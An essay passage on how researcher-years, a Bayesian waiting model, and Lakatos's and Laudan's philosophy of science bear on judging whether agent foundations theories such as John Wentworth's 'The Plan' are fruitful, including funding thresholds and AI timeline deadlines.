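### Calendar years and researcher-years

Calendar years are a poor measure of how hard people have tried. This came up in the discussion of *The Plan*, a 2021 post by the agent foundations researcher John Wentworth. He wanted to clear up the basic confusions about agency first, and then build an AI system that learns what humans value. He guessed that advanced AI was 10 to 15 years away and gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time. An obvious objection was that MIRI had studied agency for years and made slow progress.

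Wentworth answered that MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AI system with certain guarantees, whereas he wanted to understand agents in general, including bacteria, cats and markets. His example is the problem of agents that copy themselves. To Wentworth this looks like a basic model of evolution, which researchers could check against real organisms. MIRI instead studied proof systems that prove things about their successors, and nobody would choose that approach to study evolution. So he did not take MIRI's slow progress as strong evidence that a general theory is hard to find.

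In the comments, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI disagreed, saying that MIRI had always been interested in agency in general and that its researchers used proof systems because those were the models they could prove things about. MIRI's agent foundations staff had changed almost completely twice, and he thought each group had pursued the same subject. He proposed that Wentworth take MIRI's lack of progress at least as seriously as if MIRI had worked on exactly Wentworth's problem for half as long.

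Garrabrant added that this was not a large adjustment, because over the previous decade MIRI had employed only about four agent foundations researchers whose work outsiders could see. Wentworth replied that this sounded right. Four people over ten years make 40 researcher-years, or 20 after the discount. A mathematics department with 40 members puts in 40 researcher-years every year.

Other parts of the field are about as small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on Wentworth's own topic. *Research Agenda*, a proposal for building world models that stand on their own, argues that almost nobody has worked on its problem, so there is no long record of failure to explain. It describes success within a decade as realistic.

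Researcher-years are a better unit than calendar years, but they have problems too. Ten people can't find a definition in a tenth of the time if each step depends on the one before. Researchers also differ in ability, and Garrabrant admitted he found this hard to take into account. Finally, a theory may have few researchers because many others looked at it and saw little in it. Dewey's argument from missing advocates then applies, making the small number of researcher-years weak evidence against the theory.

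### A simple model of waiting

How much should silence count? As an illustration, suppose that one theory in five is fruitful and that barren theories never pay off. Suppose also that the lags of fruitful theories follow an exponential distribution, which means that a fruitful theory that is still silent has the same chance of paying off in every year. If the median lag is m years, a fraction 2^(−t/m) of fruitful theories are still silent after t years. By Bayes' theorem,

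P(fruitful | silent for t years) = 0.2 · 2^(−t/m) / (0.2 · 2^(−t/m) + 0.8).

Suppose 20 of 100 theories are fruitful. If the median lag before a fruitful theory shows results is 5 years, then after ten years 5 of the 20 will have shown no results, and neither will any of the 80 barren theories. The probability that a theory without results is fruitful will therefore have fallen from 20% to about 6%. If the median lag is 40 years, about 17 of the fruitful theories will have shown no results after ten years, and the probability will still be about 17%.

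Each median lag that passes without results halves the odds that the theory is fruitful. Bringing the probability down to 5% takes about two and a quarter median lags, which is 11 years in the first case and 90 in the second.

Nobody knows the median lag for theories of agency. If medians of 5 and 40 years are equally likely, ten silent years lower the probability that a theory is fruitful to 12%. Of the fruitful theories still silent by then, 77% would have the 40-year median. A defender who says "if my theory is fruitful, it must be a slow one" is therefore probably right, but the theory is still less likely to be fruitful than it was at the start.

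If lags are long, silence is weak evidence, so the judgement has to rest on earlier signs. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds that a theory is fruitful, which cancels one median lag of silence, or 40 years for the slow theories. Someone who thinks that theories of agency take decades should therefore care a great deal about whether they solve old problems or make sharp predictions in the meantime. A defender who asks for patience and also dismisses those signs leaves nothing that could count against the theory in the next few decades.

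The same formula works with researcher-years. If the median lag is 20 researcher-years, MIRI's 40 would reduce the probability to 6%, or to 11% after Garrabrant's discount. If the median lag is 200, they would reduce it to 18%, or to 19% after the discount. So the disagreement between Wentworth and Garrabrant matters much only if a fruitful theory of agency produces results fairly quickly.

Real lags probably don't follow this distribution exactly. A payoff is unlikely in the first year or two because hardly anyone has read the theory, and the chance may drop again once its founders give up.

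### Lakatos and Feyerabend on time limits

In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1978) tried to say which signs matter while a theory is still developing. He judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its researchers refuse to give up, and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The hard core of Newton's programme is his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. If a planet strayed from its predicted path, a Newtonian might revise an assumption about the atmosphere or suggest that another planet was nearby.

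Such adjustments are legitimate if they lead to new predictions and some of these come true. Lakatos then calls the programme progressive. He calls it degenerating if its researchers only explain facts after they are known, or explain what a rival programme discovered first. One of his examples of progress is Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return. The comet returned in 1758, after both men had died.

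At first Lakatos counted a fact as novel only if nobody already knew it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he later accepted an amendment by his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts if nobody designed the programme's hard core to explain it. Astronomers had known for decades about a small shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein did not develop general relativity to explain this shift, so the fact that it does counts in the theory's favour.

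This amendment helps theorists like Altair, who thinks he already has enough data. On Zahar's view, explaining existing data could count in a theory's favor, provided nobody chose the theory's definitions to fit them.

Lakatos meant his standard for empirical science, but one can apply a similar standard to theorems. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer dropped the market from logical induction but kept its core, the test against every efficient strategy. Their new theorems about decisions count as progress within mathematics. By contrast, the usual answer to the dark-room objection protects the free energy principle without predicting anything new.

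Lakatos sets no date by which a degenerating programme must recover. He denies that science can have "instant" rationality and warns that even a programme that is far behind may recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit forbids nothing, because a researcher who may wait can always wait a little longer. But scientists who adopted a time limit would sometimes abandon a programme just before it recovered.

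In 1974 Peter Urbach, encouraged by his teacher Lakatos, judged that the research programme that tried to explain differences in IQ between groups by their environments was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that later generations scored far higher than earlier generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this put the environmental programme in the lead.

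Lakatos replied to Feyerabend that his standard was for appraising programmes, not for advising scientists. Researchers may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing, and the scores of both sides should be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times". Feyerabend compared this to a police force that may call people criminals but never arrest anyone. Lakatos did not consistently limit himself to appraisal, since he also advised journals to reject papers from degenerating programmes and foundations to refuse them money.

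Still, a public record of a theory's progress is useful, and Wentworth has kept one by publishing a review of his plan nearly every year. His main idea is that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts because of how the world is structured. In a box of gas, for example, collisions quickly make almost everything about the individual molecules unpredictable. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict anything, whoever is predicting.

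In *The Plan*, John Wentworth expected the field to have a general roadmap and a set of tools within about five years, around the end of 2026. A year later he reported that the theory was advancing faster than expected and its application slightly slower, which he said can be a warning that a theory is losing touch with reality. In 2023 and 2024 he and his colleague David Lorell spent several months trying to build an image editor based on the theory. It did not work well, and they learned little. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope that the whole field would soon settle on a common approach, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

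*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes a mathematical condition for such shared concepts as a major foothold, but Wentworth doesn't yet know what the next foothold will look like. Some commenters doubt that this is much progress. One thinks the theory has too few examples for how much it is meant to explain, and another says it clarifies only some extremely simple cases.

By Lakatos's standard, this programme has developed its theory but has made few successful predictions. We can say this with some confidence after five years only because Wentworth wrote down what he expected.

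### Pursuing a theory and accepting it

The American philosopher Larry Laudan offered a way around Feyerabend's dilemma in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He distinguished accepting a theory (treating it as if it were true) from pursuing it (working on it to see where it leads). Scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems so far, but they may reasonably pursue one that has solved fewer if it is making faster progress. Galileo's physics, for example, at first explained much less than Aristotle's but was improving quickly enough to deserve attention.

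Progress is easy to overestimate in a young theory, since going from one theorem to three looks like rapid growth. A funder and an engineer also need to wait different lengths of time before judging it.

A funder decides only whether to pursue a theory, so the decision depends on what the research costs and what it might achieve. Suppose success would be worth 100 times the yearly cost of the research. Another year is then worth funding if the chance of success in that year is above 1%. In the waiting model with a median lag of 5 years, a fruitful theory has a 13% chance of succeeding each year. At the start, the theory has a 20% probability of being fruitful, so its chance of success in the coming year is 2.6%. This chance falls below 1% after about eight years without success, and the funder should then stop.

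With a median lag of 40 years, the chance is only 0.3% in the first year, so the funder should never start. If a payoff were worth 1,000 times the yearly cost, the funder should continue for 25 years in the first case and about 81 in the second. This answers Feyerabend, because the cost of another year determines the last reasonable year to continue, even though the evidence never identifies one.

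An engineer who declares a machine safe because of a theory needs a high probability that the theory describes that machine, and years of waiting can't provide this without successful tests. A theory with a 17% chance of being fruitful may deserve a grant, but nobody should stake lives on it. Open Philanthropy made a similar distinction in 2017, when it funded MIRI's research while remaining sceptical of it.

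An engineer can use a theorem without accepting the whole theory it comes from. If an agent meets the conditions of the world-model theorem, the theorem's error bound already holds, whether or not the theory later succeeds.

### Theories with a deadline

Many people want a theory of agency before advanced AI arrives, which is why a MIRI essay quoted Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline". The essay also cites a similar worry from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, who thinks technology is about to leave philosophy completely behind. For this purpose, a theory has to prove fruitful before advanced AI arrives.

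AI forecasts published in 2026 differ by more than 20 years. In late July, the forecasts on the site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among people with excellent forecasting records. Both medians assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave a median probability of 80%.

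Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much more than Metaculus requires for "weakly general AI". The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Suppose researchers state a new theory today and it has a 20% chance of being fruitful. The table shows how likely it is, in the waiting model, to have proved fruitful by each date.

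| Forecast | Years from now | Payoff in time, median lag 5 years | Payoff in time, median lag 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, 2028 | 2 | 5% | 1% |
| First general AI system, 2032 | 6 | 11% | 2% |
| Experts' median, 2050 | 24 | 19% | 7% |

A long lag therefore excuses a theory's lack of success only if there is no deadline. After ten years without a success, a slow theory is almost three times as likely to be fruitful as a fast one (17% against 6%), but it is less likely to succeed by October 2032 (about 2% against 3%).

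Small chances like these can still be worth funding if success would help prevent a catastrophe. But the same researchers could work on other ways to prevent it, so the funder has to compare the theory with those. *Research Agenda* warns that someone who starts too abstractly won't reach a practical method in time, and gives some work in agent foundations as an example.

Wentworth, by contrast, wrote in *The Plan* that he would change his strategy only if advanced AI were 18 to 24 months away, about the time he would need to put something together from whatever people understood by then. Until then, he thinks even partial progress on the basic confusions is worth far more than anything else he could do. He compares the task to getting from medieval castles to skyscrapers, which required learning about materials and structures rather than making stone towers a little taller each time.

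Whether this is right depends on how useful an unfinished theory is. The waiting model assumes that a theory delivers its benefits all at once, but it can also deliver them in stages. A rough bound on an agent's world model is useful before anyone finds a better one, but an unfinished definition of a goal may be useless, or harmful if engineers trust it. Wentworth's rule also requires knowing when advanced AI is two years away. That point has already arrived if we use Metaculus's date for weakly general AI, but it is more than 20 years away if we use the experts' median.

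### Whether AI help shortens the lag

AI systems can now write publishable proofs, which suggests that theories of agency might become fruitful sooner than older theories did. How much sooner depends on how much of the work consists of proofs. Suppose people would need 40 years to make a theory fruitful, and proving theorems is 30% of the work. If machines did all the proofs instantly, the rest would still take 28 years. To cut the total to ten years, machines would have to do three quarters of the work instantly, including much of the search for the right definitions.

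Wentworth expects that search to remain the bottleneck. *The Plan − 2025 Update* accepts that if advanced AI comes soon, researchers will have to hand part of the work to AI systems, but people must still understand enough to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. That is hard with definitions, because a computer can check a proof, but no computer could have shown Gödel in 1934 whether Church's definition captured the notion of calculation.

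Others expect that AI systems can do this part too. *Towards the operationalization of philosophy and wisdom* describes philosophy as the study of confusing questions, with agent foundations as one example, and argues that AI systems at or above human level would be good at it. If so, much of the help would arrive with the systems that the theory was supposed to make safe. Researchers would then have to trust a machine's definition of a safe agent before they had a theory for judging whether to trust the machine. AI help may also speed up AI development, in which case both the theory's results and the deadline for them would come sooner.

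With AI help, a lack of evidence that a theory is fruitful would also count more strongly against it. Suppose again that the median lag is 200 researcher-years. After ten years without such evidence from four human researchers, the probability that the theory is fruitful would still be 18%. If AI also did the equivalent of 100 researcher-years of work each year, that probability would fall below 1%. Defenders who expect this much help from AI should therefore be willing to accept a verdict within a decade.
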